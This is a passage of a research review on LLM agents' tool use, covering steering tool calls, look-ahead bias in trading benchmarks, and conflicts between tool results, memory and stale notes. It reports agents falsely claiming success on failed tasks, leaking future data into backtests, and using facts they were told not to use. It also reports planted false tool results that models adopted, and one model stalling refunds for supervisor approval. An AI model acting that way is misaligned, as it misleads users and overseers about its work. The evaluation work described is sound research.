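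*AlphaDiana* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Kimi model on two sets of hard questions in two harnesses, with and without tools. Removing the tools lowered accuracy in three of four cases in one harness and raised it in three of four in the other. In the second harness, Kimi attempted 30 competition problems four times each and got 104 of the 120 attempts right with tools and 116 without them. But with tools it solved every problem at least once, while without them it solved 29 every time and never solved the other. An agent with one chance per decision would do better without tools here, and one that can check several attempts might do better with them.

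Some of the variation comes from how the model reasons. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) added tools to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The success rate rose for a reasoning model but fell for a non-reasoning one. The non-reasoning model called tools that did not exist and more often reported success on tasks it had failed.

### How a model decides whether to call

An agent could avoid much of the tax by calling a tool only when it will help. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, traced this decision inside the model Qwen3-8B. The model starts each tool call with a special marker, so the first token of its reply shows its choice. The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model called a tool when asked to *write* a function and replied in text when asked to *discuss* it. They kept 500 pairs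 in which the verb changed the choice, and used 300 to look for an internal signal and 200 to test it.

A language model processes its context in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Gong and colleagues took this list, h, at layer 24 for the last token of the prompt, and averaged the difference within the pairs:

μ = mean [h(write) − h(discuss)]

Adding μ, a direction in the model's internal state, made the model call a tool on every "discuss" request, and subtracting it on "write" requests stopped every call. The wording of the prompts stayed the same, so changing the internal state along this one direction was enough to control whether the model called a tool.

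Adding or subtracting μ had less effect on the choice between calling a tool and writing text in longer tasks. The experimenters applied the same μ to conversations from τ²-Bench, a customer-service simulation, with 16 to 43 tools available. Subtracting it stopped 36.7 per cent of calls, and adding it produced calls on 70.0 per cent of the turns that would otherwise have been text. A random list of numbers of the same size changed the choice at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

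Gong and colleagues also found where the tendency to call comes from by deleting parts of the prompt. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for requests with verbs such as "discuss". Without the template that shows the model how to write a call, the probability was almost zero for both kinds of request. With the template alone, and no tool described, it was above 0.99 for both. The template therefore makes the model call by default, and some requests suppress that default.

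Six other models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, showed the same general pattern, though the signal gave weaker control in Granite. All seven models are fairly small, and the experiments tested what triggers a call, not whether the call was a good idea.

A default like this would lead to unnecessary calls, and other experiments find them. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *To Call or Not to Call*, studied six small models on requests that sometimes lacked essential details, such as a request to play music that did not name the song. The right response there is to ask, but the models often called the tool anyway. Shi and colleagues fitted the probability of a call as

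P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

where m is the strength of internal features that favour calling minus the strength of those against, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. With no built-in bias, β₀ would be zero and evenly balanced features would give a probability of one half. In all six models β₀ was positive. Cancelling it raised accuracy on requests that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of the six, with little harm to necessary calls.

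Telling the model to make fewer tool calls is a less selective remedy. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks ranging from easy ones that need no tool to hard ones that are nearly impossible without one. By default, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. An instruction to use tools sparingly removed useful calls along with wasteful ones. For a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, cutting an average of one call per task lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones.

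Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason first about whether it needed a tool also reduced its accuracy from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent, because it described tool calls without issuing them. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that letting a model think first almost eliminated unnecessary calls but increased the number of necessary ones it missed.

Sun and colleagues had more success training a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task the model would fail and one it would solve, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 per cent of the time. The harness used the prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 per cent. The internal numbers therefore contain information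 about the models' limits that their default behaviour does not use well.

A model that needs help does not always benefit from a call, however. Wu and colleagues could also predict need from a model's internal state, but they could not reliably predict whether a call would improve the answer, which depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. When GPT-OSS-120B searched on every question, 44 per cent of the answers that had room for improvement got better, but 32 per cent of those that were already good got worse. Nor do all models call tools by default. One Mistral model never searched when it had the choice, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

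Many tool calls do not change the agent's answer. *ToolGate* (2026) recorded the answers that agents working with images would have given just before and just after each call. It found that 11.8 per cent of calls turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9 per cent did the reverse and 78.3 per cent left the answer unchanged. These figures understate the value of calls in a sequence, because a call that leaves the answer unchanged may still prepare for a later one. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models and found that they often made calls without using the evidence returned.

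### When the tool itself is unreliable

All these drawbacks arise even when the tools work properly. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the tools do not. They used logs of real interactions to identify five kinds of *tool noise*: failed calls, incomplete results, false results, misleading content and large amounts of irrelevant text. They then had a language model insert such faults into existing tests and, for comparison, insert *user noise*, such as vague or contradictory instructions.

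Across 24 model configurations, noise reduced scores by an average of 20.8 per cent. Tool noise did more damage than user noise. On τ²-Bench, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with user noise and to 0.61 with tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess what a badly worded request means, but can learn what is in a customer's record only by calling a tool. Failed calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise, and faults in the middle of a task did more harm than those near the start or end.

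In most settings, models with reasoning switched on lost a larger share of their score than models without it. Wang and colleagues found that these models often treated a spurious result as an important clue and built a plausible argument around it.

These figures probably overstate the harm from everyday faults, because the experimenters tuned the noise-generating instructions to hurt the performance of one strong model, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. They also did not run the same tasks without tools, so the results cannot show how unreliable a tool has to be before an agent does better without it.

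That point depends on how much the tool adds when it works. The chemistry simulator that added 41.5 points for the best model could lose half its benefit and still be well worth calling. For GPT-4.1 mini on HotpotQA, working tools added 1.57 points, but 2.18 points were lost to overhead and format, so any fault in the tools would increase an existing net loss.

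## How much tools reduce reliance on recalled facts

Tools help most with facts that a model never learned or learned badly. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) measured this effect by having several recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, match the medical terms in a text to entries in SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of clinical concepts. Each entry has a long numeric code, so a model that recalls one imperfectly can easily write a code that doesn't exist. Without access to the catalogue, the models invented between 10.89 per cent (Claude Opus) and 19.34 per cent (Claude Sonnet) of the codes they wrote, depending on the version of the task. When each distinct code is counted only once, the range rises to 19.47 to 52.50 per cent, which suggests that the models recall common codes and make up rare ones.

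When software searched the catalogue and added the results to the prompt, the two Claude models invented just one code each. These figures exclude real codes given for the wrong condition. Because the software did the searching, they show the value of having the entries in the context but not the value of letting the model fetch them.

A program can easily catch an invented code by checking whether it exists. Correct recall can be harder to deal with, because a model tested on past events can remember how they turned out and appear to have worked out the answer.

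### Recall that passes for reasoning

Suppose an experimenter tests the shop's agent on records from a week in 2022 when a storm flooded the city. The sales history shows a slight rise, and the model's training data included reports of the storm. On Monday the agent orders 200 umbrellas, citing the rise in sales, and sells them all by Friday. Its stated reason fits the data, but it could not repeat this success in a live shop, because its training data would not include next week's weather.

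This is *look-ahead bias*, which *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) describes as the use of information that was not available at the time of the prediction. It makes a model look better than it would be in real time. Trading tests are especially exposed to it because most are *backtests*, which replay past prices and calculate what a strategy would have earned. Much of the useful price history predates the model's *training cutoff*, the date of the latest material it learned from, and its training data is full of share prices and explanations of why they moved. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) point out in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that an audit of the test's data cannot find this bias, because the bias is in the model's weights.

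Researchers can test for such memories by asking a model about the past without giving it any data. Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual US stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The guesses had the right direction 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not reliably different from zero. Memory varies by model, and the correlation for the small Llama 3.2 3B was only 0.06 for 2022.

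*MemTrial* (2026) uses a similar probe for whole asset classes, giving the model only a date. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* builds a currency portfolio entirely from the returns the model recalls, then uses it as a control to correct for forecasts that merely reflect those memories.

### A trading test that hides the names

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues released KTD-FIN, a benchmark designed to separate what an agent remembers from what it works out. The agent manages a portfolio of shares from the CSI300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. It starts with one million yuan and can trade every day. The simulator fills orders at the next day's opening price and charges 0.05 per cent on purchases and 0.15 per cent on sales.

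The only market data the agent gets are prices, trading volumes and figures computed from them, such as a stock's return over the past 20 days. It gets no news, company accounts or analysts' reports. If it justifies a purchase by citing a company's brand or industry, it must have recalled that information or made it up.

Zhu and colleagues vary what the agent can recognise with four levels of *masking*:

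- *Bright* shows real stock codes and real dates.
- *Stock-blind* hides the codes and shows the dates.
- *Date-blind* shows the codes and hides the dates.
- *Blinded* hides both.

They also vary the information and tools the agent gets. In the *memory-only* mode, it sees stock identifiers and the state of its account, but no prices. In the *fixed-candidate* mode, the harness adds a table of figures for a short list of stocks. In the *open-research* mode, the agent has six tools, which describe the market, rank stocks, show one stock's price history, compare several stocks, list the agent's holdings and check draft orders against the rules. The opening prompt in this mode contains no market data, so the agent has to request all of it.

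Masking is harder with tools, because any result could give a name away. The harness therefore translates labels in both directions:

1. At the start of a run, it gives every stock an alias. The liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose real code is SH600519, might become asset_0042. The aliases stay the same throughout the run and change for the next one.
2. The model requests the price history of asset_0042.
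3. The harness replaces the alias with SH600519 and queries the database.
4. Before adding the result to the context, it changes the code back to asset_0042 and replaces each date with a count of days, such as day_+12.
5. It translates the model's orders in the same way before carrying them out.

The returns and volatilities still come from the real stock, so the evidence stays the same. But an unusual price history might reveal the company. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave ten leading models 200 masked sets of tool results each and asked them to identify the stock and the date. No model's first guess was the right stock more than 3.0 per cent of the time. With five guesses, the best model reached 10.2 per cent. At most 1.5 per cent of attempts had both the right stock among the five guesses and a date within seven trading days of the true one.

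These rates are low, but some are well above chance. Random guessing would get the stock right 0.3 per cent of the time with one guess and 1.4 per cent with five. The test also used separate snapshots, whereas a trading agent follows the same stocks for weeks and might recognise more of them. The mask therefore removes most, but not quite all, of the opportunity for recall.

### What tools and masking changed

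Zhu and colleagues ran only one model, StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash, in all three modes. They used test periods of about 43 trading days between April 2024 and April 2026, with five runs in each condition. The table shows the median returns for Step-3.5-Flash in per cent.

| What the agent had | Real names and dates | Both masked |
|---|---|---|
| Six tools | −2.11 | −1.83 |
| Prepared table | −3.61 | −3.76 |
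| Identifiers only | −0.16 | 0.00 |

The agent with tools lost 1.50 points less than the agent with the table when names were real, and 1.93 points less when they were masked. The advantage of the tools therefore did not depend on knowing the names. It may come from the different information available to the two agents rather than from calling tools. The agent with the table could buy only from the short list that the harness had picked, while the agent with tools could search the whole index, choose how to rank it and look at individual price histories.

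Masking changed the median return by less than 0.3 points in every mode. The highest return in the table is zero, from the masked agent that received only identifiers. It had no information to trade on and held cash. When given real names, the same agent traded and lost a little. Its prompt contained no prices, so the names alone must have led it to trade.

Three other models ran with tools only, once with real names and once masked. All three did better with names:

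| Model | Real names and dates | Both masked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15 | −1.43 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97 | −4.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40 | −1.44 |

These gaps of 1.0 to 1.3 points could come from the models' memories of how the stocks moved, but trading costs could explain most of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7. When names were hidden, its annual trading rose from 21.4 to 73.5 times the value of its portfolio. At an average cost of 0.10 per cent, the extra trading would lower its 43-day return by about 0.9 points. GPT-5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 traded only slightly more when names were hidden, so trading costs do not explain their gaps.

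The effect of names is clearer in the reasons that Step-3.5-Flash recorded for its orders. With real names, it bought Kweichow Moutai partly as a "liquor leader" and Yangtze Power as a "defensive utility", though its data included nothing about either business. Zhu and colleagues do not specify which mode produced each reason, but some reasons cite a stock's place in "the screen", which fits the output of the ranking tool. The model drew on company reputations even though both the tool prompt and the table prompt included an instruction to use only the information provided.

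Zhu and colleagues also count the model's remark that shares in the chipmaker SMIC had jumped on 18 October as an example of recall. This example is weaker, because the model could have learned of the jump from a dated price history.

When the codes were visible and the dates hidden, the model still wrote about the rare-earth industry. When the codes were hidden and the dates visible, the company descriptions disappeared, but the model still called one stock's valuation "elevated" without any data on valuations. When both were hidden, it cited only returns, rankings, volatility and losses in the quoted reasons. A model's stated reason may not be what drove its choice, but the behaviour of the agent given only identifiers also suggests that identifiers prompted recall. The tools gave the agent evidence but did not stop it from recalling facts, while masking removed the cue that triggered the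 recall.

### Separating stock picking from a rising market

An agent can also make money without remembering or working out anything, simply by holding shares while the market rises. Zhu and colleagues separate this gain from skill with a standard method from finance called *return attribution*. For each day, they fit an equation to all the stocks in the index:

rᵢ = f + Σₖ xᵢₖ λₖ + εᵢ

Here rᵢ is the day's return on stock i, and f is the part of that return common to all stocks. A *style* is a measurable trait, such as high volatility or strong returns over the past year. The term xᵢₖ is how strongly stock i showed style k before the day began, and λₖ is the day's return to that style. The remainder, εᵢ, is specific to the stock.

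To split the agent's return into market, style and stock-selection parts, we weight each stock's terms by the share of the agent's money in that stock. The selection part is Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ, where wᵢ is the share in stock i, and is used as a measure of *alpha*, or skill at picking stocks. Suppose an agent's portfolio rises by 1.2 per cent, the market part of its return is 1 per cent, and its preference for volatile stocks earns another 0.5 per cent. Its selection return is then −0.3 per cent, which means its picks did worse than their traits would predict, even though it made money.

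Ten models traded from January 2024 to April 2026 with tools and full masking. The table gives average contributions over several runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Total | Selection | Style | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +53.3 | −4.7 | +15.5 | +42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +48.6 | −7.4 | +26.4 | +29.6 |
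| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +33.3 | −13.7 | +17.5 | +29.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | −38.5 | +23.6 | +38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +18.6 | −43.0 | +23.1 | +38.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | +5.1 | −61.9 | +27.5 | +39.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

Every agent gained from the market and from its preferred styles, but only Claude Opus 4.7 avoided losing money on stock selection, and its gain was close to zero. Ranking agents by return can hide poor stock selection. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest median return (61.26 per cent) but ranked sixth on selection. The four agents with the worst selection also traded the most, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year.

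Zhu and colleagues also trained 18 simpler statistical models on earlier price data for the same task. Fourteen of them beat the index's gain of 36.92 per cent, compared with five of the ten language-model agents. The attribution is limited because the equation includes only nine styles, and the effect of any other style would be counted as stock selection. The results also cover only one market over little more than two years. Even so, the leading agents' large returns are not evidence that they could pick stocks.

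### Other ways to keep the future out

Masking can remove useful knowledge along with the memories. An agent that knows a company sells umbrellas can make better use of a weather forecast. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the information lost by hiding names and numbers did more harm than the look-ahead bias that hiding them was meant to remove.

Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff lets it use its general knowledge but not recall the outcomes. However, the test period is short, differs between models and shrinks to almost nothing with each new release. Short tests are also noisy. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

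Li and colleagues try to suppress recall while the model generates its answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts at once. One contains the financial data. The other names the company and date, leaves out the data, and asks the model to recall what happened. At each token, the software combines the model's scores for the possible next tokens:

combined score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

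where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model is choosing between "buy" and "sell", and the data favour "buy" by 1 point, which gives it a probability of 73 per cent. If memory favours "buy" by 2 points and α is 0.5, the combined lead is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the probability falls to 62 per cent.

To set α, the software has the model complete a sentence about whether the stock went up or down after the date. The correction grows when the model is more confident than it usually is about that company, which suggests that it remembers that particular date. Steady confidence in a famous company leads to little correction, because it may reflect only a general opinion.

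With FinCAD, the average return of the model Qwen2.5-14B on five large US stocks from 2010 to 2020 fell by 45.4 per cent. Its trades in Nvidia turned $100,000 into $237,000 instead of $1,089,000. To check whether FinCAD had simply made the model worse, Li and colleagues also tested it on 2025, after the model's training cutoff. Results for three of the five stocks did not change, and the other two improved slightly.

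They also tested whether the correction, FinCAD, made old data a better guide to later performance. They ranked 11 models on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, once for 2010 to 2020 and once for 2025. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.779 without any correction, 0.846 with FinCAD, 0.547 with tickers and company names replaced (masking), and 0.482 with a stronger instruction not to use later knowledge. This is weak evidence that FinCAD beats masking, because each condition had only one run and the gain from FinCAD disappears if Qwen2.5-14B is left out. All the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights. FinCAD also needs the model's internal scores, which users of closed models often cannot get.

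Another idea is to detect remembered forecasts and discard them. Roy and colleagues tried this with *membership inference*, a family of statistical tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. The tests seemed to identify which models had seen a given date in training, with accuracy scores as high as 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. After the researchers adjusted for each model's usual level of scores, accuracy fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, because the tests had been distinguishing the models from one another rather than detecting memories. None of the resulting filters improved the portfolio's risk-adjusted return, and Roy and colleagues withdrew an earlier version's claim of a 49 per cent improvement.

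Training a model only on text from before the test period is the most direct remedy, but it is very expensive for large models. Models trained this way also provide some evidence that the bias can be small. Roy and colleagues describe a comparison in which such models predicted next-day returns from news about as profitably as a much larger conventional model.

None of these methods helps if later data enters through the prompt or a tool. Wang gives the example of a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.320 per cent per trade when the test matched headlines to share prices by date, but lost 0.067 per cent when the test used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price. Companies had published 178 of the headlines after the market closed, so the first test had traded on news that did not yet exist.

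Wang's check for such leaks replays an agent's recorded answers in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If any earlier prompt changes, information from the future must have reached it. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted in recorded runs when the chosen days were days on which the agent made decisions. When it used fixed days instead, it missed most of the leaks planted in the 2026 runs.

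Many studies do not report basic precautions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems and found that only 50 reported keeping their development and test data in chronological order. That precaution does not prevent a model from using what it already remembers.

### Agents tested in November 2026

In the most recent benchmarks, recall can still affect results, but it does not always help an agent make money. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang ran six models 91 times on US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The agents had no tools and received prices and headlines in their prompts. *Beta* measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and exposure to the market and to styles accounted for 78 per cent of the return in the median run.

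Wang compared 43 pairs of runs with and without real names. The named runs earned 1.3 points more on average, mainly because their agents held more of the market. GPT-5.6 Luna remembered 2022 well when asked directly, but real names did not improve its forecasts from market data. A model that remembers a period therefore may not use that memory in a particular task.

The effect was larger in a study of single events. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested agents just before 598 earnings announcements. Given only a stock's ticker and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of 59.2 per cent of the moves before its cutoff and 53.3 per cent after it. Given the stock's name, an agent based on Google's Gemini earned 0.326 per cent per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.255 per cent after it.

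Some of that fall could reflect different market conditions, since buying before every announcement earned good returns in 2020. But the Gemini agent's gain before the cutoff appeared only in the named runs, which suggests that it relied on memory. That gain was the largest among many combinations of models and conditions, so chance may have exaggerated it. No agent beat the simple strategy of buying before every announcement.

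Tools play a larger part in *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026). A simulated investor has a trading strategy in mind and reveals its details only when asked. The agent must find its own data, build a backtest that uses no information from after a stated date, and deliver the results. Four programming agents with web access and financial data services attempted ten such tasks three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 also attempted them without tools.

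Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero out of 100 for data without tools and 44.7 with them. Tools also raised its backtest score from 4.6 to 26.9. Its score for following the investor's strategy fell from 49.8 without tools to 38.2 with them, because a model can describe a plan without any data. The overall score rose from 20.2 to 37.1 with tools, but with only ten tasks, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

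The agents with tools did not have to recall past prices, but they had to keep later data out of their own tests, and they often failed. Only 55 of their 120 sessions passed the check that all data came from before the stated date, and only 63 passed the check that every trade came after its signal. Some sessions failed because they delivered nothing to check. But of the 35 sessions that satisfied the investor, 15 used data from after the stated date or made trades before their signals.

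No session passed every check, partly because the rules were strict. Almost every session failed two tests of completeness, and two sessions would have passed without them. Time was also short, with 70 per cent of the agents' turns reaching the five-minute limit. The tasks were still possible, since a version of Claude that kept notes on its graded attempts passed all ten, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task.

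## When tool results, recalled facts and stored notes disagree

An agent's training, stored notes and tools can each give it a different version of the same fact. Suppose the shop's agent is about to order 25 umbrellas. It recalls from training that a basic umbrella costs a shop about $5. A note it saved in March gives the supplier's price as $6, and a price lookup today returns $9. The order is worth making at $6 an umbrella, but at $9 it costs $75 more, and the shop would do better not to place it.

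If the supplier raised its price in May, the note is stale, and an agent that relies on it ignores a correct tool result. If the database has instead confused the umbrella with a larger golf umbrella, the note is still right, and an agent that relies on the lookup accepts a wrong result. The agent sees the same context in both cases. Always trusting the tool prevents the first mistake but guarantees the second, so the agent needs evidence about which source is wrong, such as the date of the note or a second lookup.

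### Recalled knowledge against a tool

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models the same questions twice, once with instructions to use only memory and once with instructions to use only tools. They discarded replies that broke these instructions and counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The questions came from five standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

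Conflicts were rarest in the large models, occurring on 14.1 per cent of questions for GPT-4o and 15.5 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The rate reached 83.2 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Groq adapted for tool use. The paper's text gives an average of 49.8 per cent, but the seven rates in its table average 39.9 per cent. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and science and far less common in the humanities and social sciences. Conflicts were associated with a 4.5-point drop in accuracy in mathematics and a 0.5-point drop in the humanities and social sciences.

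In many conflicts, the remembered answer was right or both answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, only the tool-based answer was right on 7.2 per cent of all questions, only the remembered answer on 2.7 per cent, and neither on 4.2 per cent. For the Groq model, the figures were 1.2, 38.1 and 44.0 per cent. Its tool-based answers were right on only about 12 per cent of all questions, so it was probably using the tools badly. Some conflicts may also be due to chance, because a model can give different answers when it answers the same question twice from memory.

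Cheng and colleagues then showed each model its two answers and asked it to settle the conflict. They defined *tool bias* as the chance that the model ends up wrong when only its remembered answer was right, and *memory bias* as the same chance when only the tool-based answer was right. GPT-4o had a tool bias of 41.7 per cent and a memory bias of 41.9 per cent, so it did only slightly better than chance and favoured neither source. The other three large models were similar. The three smaller ones had almost no tool bias but memory biases of 16.4 to 51.4 per cent. These figures are rough, because the large models had few such cases and Cheng and colleagues sometimes treat the two rates as measures of general reliance.

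Three remedies had mixed results. Warning the model about misinformation reduced conflicts by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Rewording the question to ask for someone's opinion reduced conflicts in four models, made no difference in one and slightly increased them in two. Retrieving extra information and adding it to the prompt worked best, reducing conflicts by 1.9 to 19.7 points. But fewer conflicts do not necessarily mean more correct answers, since a misleading passage could make both answers wrong in the same way.

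Newer models still accept many wrong results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with altered results from three tools. For each factual question, they rewrote the search results to support a plausible false answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. They also put false claims into document summaries written by a second language model, and multiplied or divided a code interpreter's output, sometimes reversing its sign. The table shows how often the models used the false content in their final answers, in per cent.

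| Tool | All questions | Questions the model had answered correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution | 35.5 | 33.5 |

All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after receiving altered search results. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted the false answer to about half of a smaller set of questions. Preferring a search result to memory is often reasonable because facts change, but the answers to arithmetic problems do not. Even so, six models adopted 40.2 per cent of wrong arithmetic results from the code tool, compared with only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same numbers. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had tools available, so the label "tool result" may not explain the whole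 gap.

Some models gave a wrong answer even though their written reasoning mentioned a conflict. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9 per cent of cases for one and 96.0 per cent for the other, and included the correct value in more than 60 per cent. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that used false content included a warning to the user.

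Naturally occurring errors may do less harm than these planted ones. *ToolGate* examined 309 cases in which an image tool's output was wrong and the agent had the right answer before the call. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them, or 13.9 per cent. A language model labelled the tool errors, and two labelling runs disagreed on 35 per cent of the sampled calls, so the 13.9 per cent figure is uncertain.

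Models do not always defer to tools, and in mathematics they sometimes err by trusting their own reasoning instead. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output in 40 to 60 per cent of wrong answers, and that the model kept its own conclusion in over half of the conflicts. The tool may not have been right each time, since a program can correctly compute the wrong thing.

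### Notes that go out of date

A stored note can also be correct when the agent saves it and wrong by the time the agent uses it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark that tests whether notes from earlier sessions lead to the right action later. For example, a simulated customer might agree on a refund in one session and revise the amount with the agent in a later one. In the final session, the agent has to issue the refund without being told the amount again. Software checks beforehand that the amount appears neither in that session's prompt nor in any database the tools can read. The agent succeeds only if it carries out the right action during the final session.

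Without notes, GPT-4.1 mini failed every task that depended on an earlier session. For tasks in which a fact from an earlier session had changed, the next table gives the range of average success rates across three agent models and three kinds of work (customer support, IT operations and personal assistance). The costs in the table are for GPT-4.1 mini on simpler customer-support tasks and include the calls that maintain the notes.

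| What the agent receives from earlier sessions | Success rate | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00–0.05 | $0.00046 |
| A list of facts, with old values overwritten | 0.70–1.00 | $0.00066 |
| Passages found by similarity search | 0.30–0.95 | $0.00073 |
| A summary rewritten after each session | 0.80–1.00 | $0.00095 |
| The complete transcripts | 1.00 | $0.00126 |

Similarity search does badly because it can return the old and new values together without showing which is newer. In the first round of tests, the search put the correct value in the context 55 times, but GPT-4.1 mini acted on it in only 30 of those cases. Overwriting the old value removes the conflict before the agent sees it. Combining the fact list with search worked worse than using the list alone, because the search brought the old values back.

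Mishra and Mishra also inserted stale records into the notes for customer-support tasks, at rates of 10 and 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the success rate fell by 0.25 with the combined design and by 0.20 with the fact list alone, though the second drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could be due to chance.

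The fact list was the cheapest useful design. It added about a fiftieth of a cent per session, which almost any task would justify. Complete transcripts cost nearly twice as much and did not always help with tasks that combined several facts. However, the fact list depends on the software that extracts the facts. On one set of IT tasks, its success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.40 when a language model replaced the hand-written extraction rules.

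An agent may have a good reason not to act on a correct note. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75 per cent of the changed-refund tasks even with full transcripts. It quoted the right amounts but asked for a supervisor's approval, pointing out that the only evidence for them was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. MERIT counts this as a failure, although a fraudster could create the same record.

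MERIT does not yet show whether agents check a note before acting on it, because Mishra and Mishra left that analysis to future work. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests this directly. The agent inherits six one-line notes about a business and may look up the original records behind two of them. One note reports that a targeted discount lost customers and must not be used again. A newer record, which the lookup would return, has withdrawn that finding. A competitor then cuts its price, which gives the agent a reason to use the discount.

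This note included a bad result and a ban, and six models looked up its source in only 20.1 per cent of the main runs. When the note left both out, they looked up the source in 66.9 per cent of runs. The models therefore checked less often when the note seemed to settle the matter. When the ban was out of date, they followed it in 116 of 150 runs.

Nakayashiki then kept the limit of two lookups but used one of them to fetch the record behind the ban. Decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models could use the correction when they saw it, so they failed mainly in choosing what to check. Ten more models showed the same pattern. When the original models were allowed four lookups, they checked the critical note in 88.7 per cent of runs.

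Adding a sentence that told the agent to prefer checking notes that state a limit on an action it is considering also helped. In a version with three such notes, one of them stale, this rule raised the share of decisions that matched the current record by 89.3 percentage points. The rule suits this scenario especially well because the stale note bans the action that the situation favours. A stale note that encourages an action, such as the $6 umbrella price, might still go unchecked.

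In these tests, the newer record explicitly withdraws the old one, which makes the correction easy to recognise, but often the agent has to infer that a note no longer holds. For example, a message that a customer has moved abroad may not mention their saved local delivery slot, even though the move makes it useless. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios with implicit conflicts like this in *STALE*, and the best model answered only 55.2 per cent of the questions correctly.

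### Notes that are true but irrelevant

A note can also cause a mistake even when it is true. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied how a user's personal preferences affect the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool for work. In one example, a user who likes to skim novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent sets the tool's validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". The user's reading habit does not conflict with the request, but it has no bearing on how carefully the agent should check the catalogue.

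Their benchmark, MemDrift, contains 105 such scenarios. The model receives each work request with no notes, with neutral notes about the user's life, or with *biased* notes that show a trait such as impatience or thrift. For each scenario, the researchers list the settings that matter for performance, safety, security or compliance with regulations. They then calculate

degradation rate = settings that became worse than in the call without notes ÷ all the settings that matter

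Across eight models, the average rate was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. The neutral notes matched the biased ones in length and format, so the difference comes from the notes' content rather than their presence.

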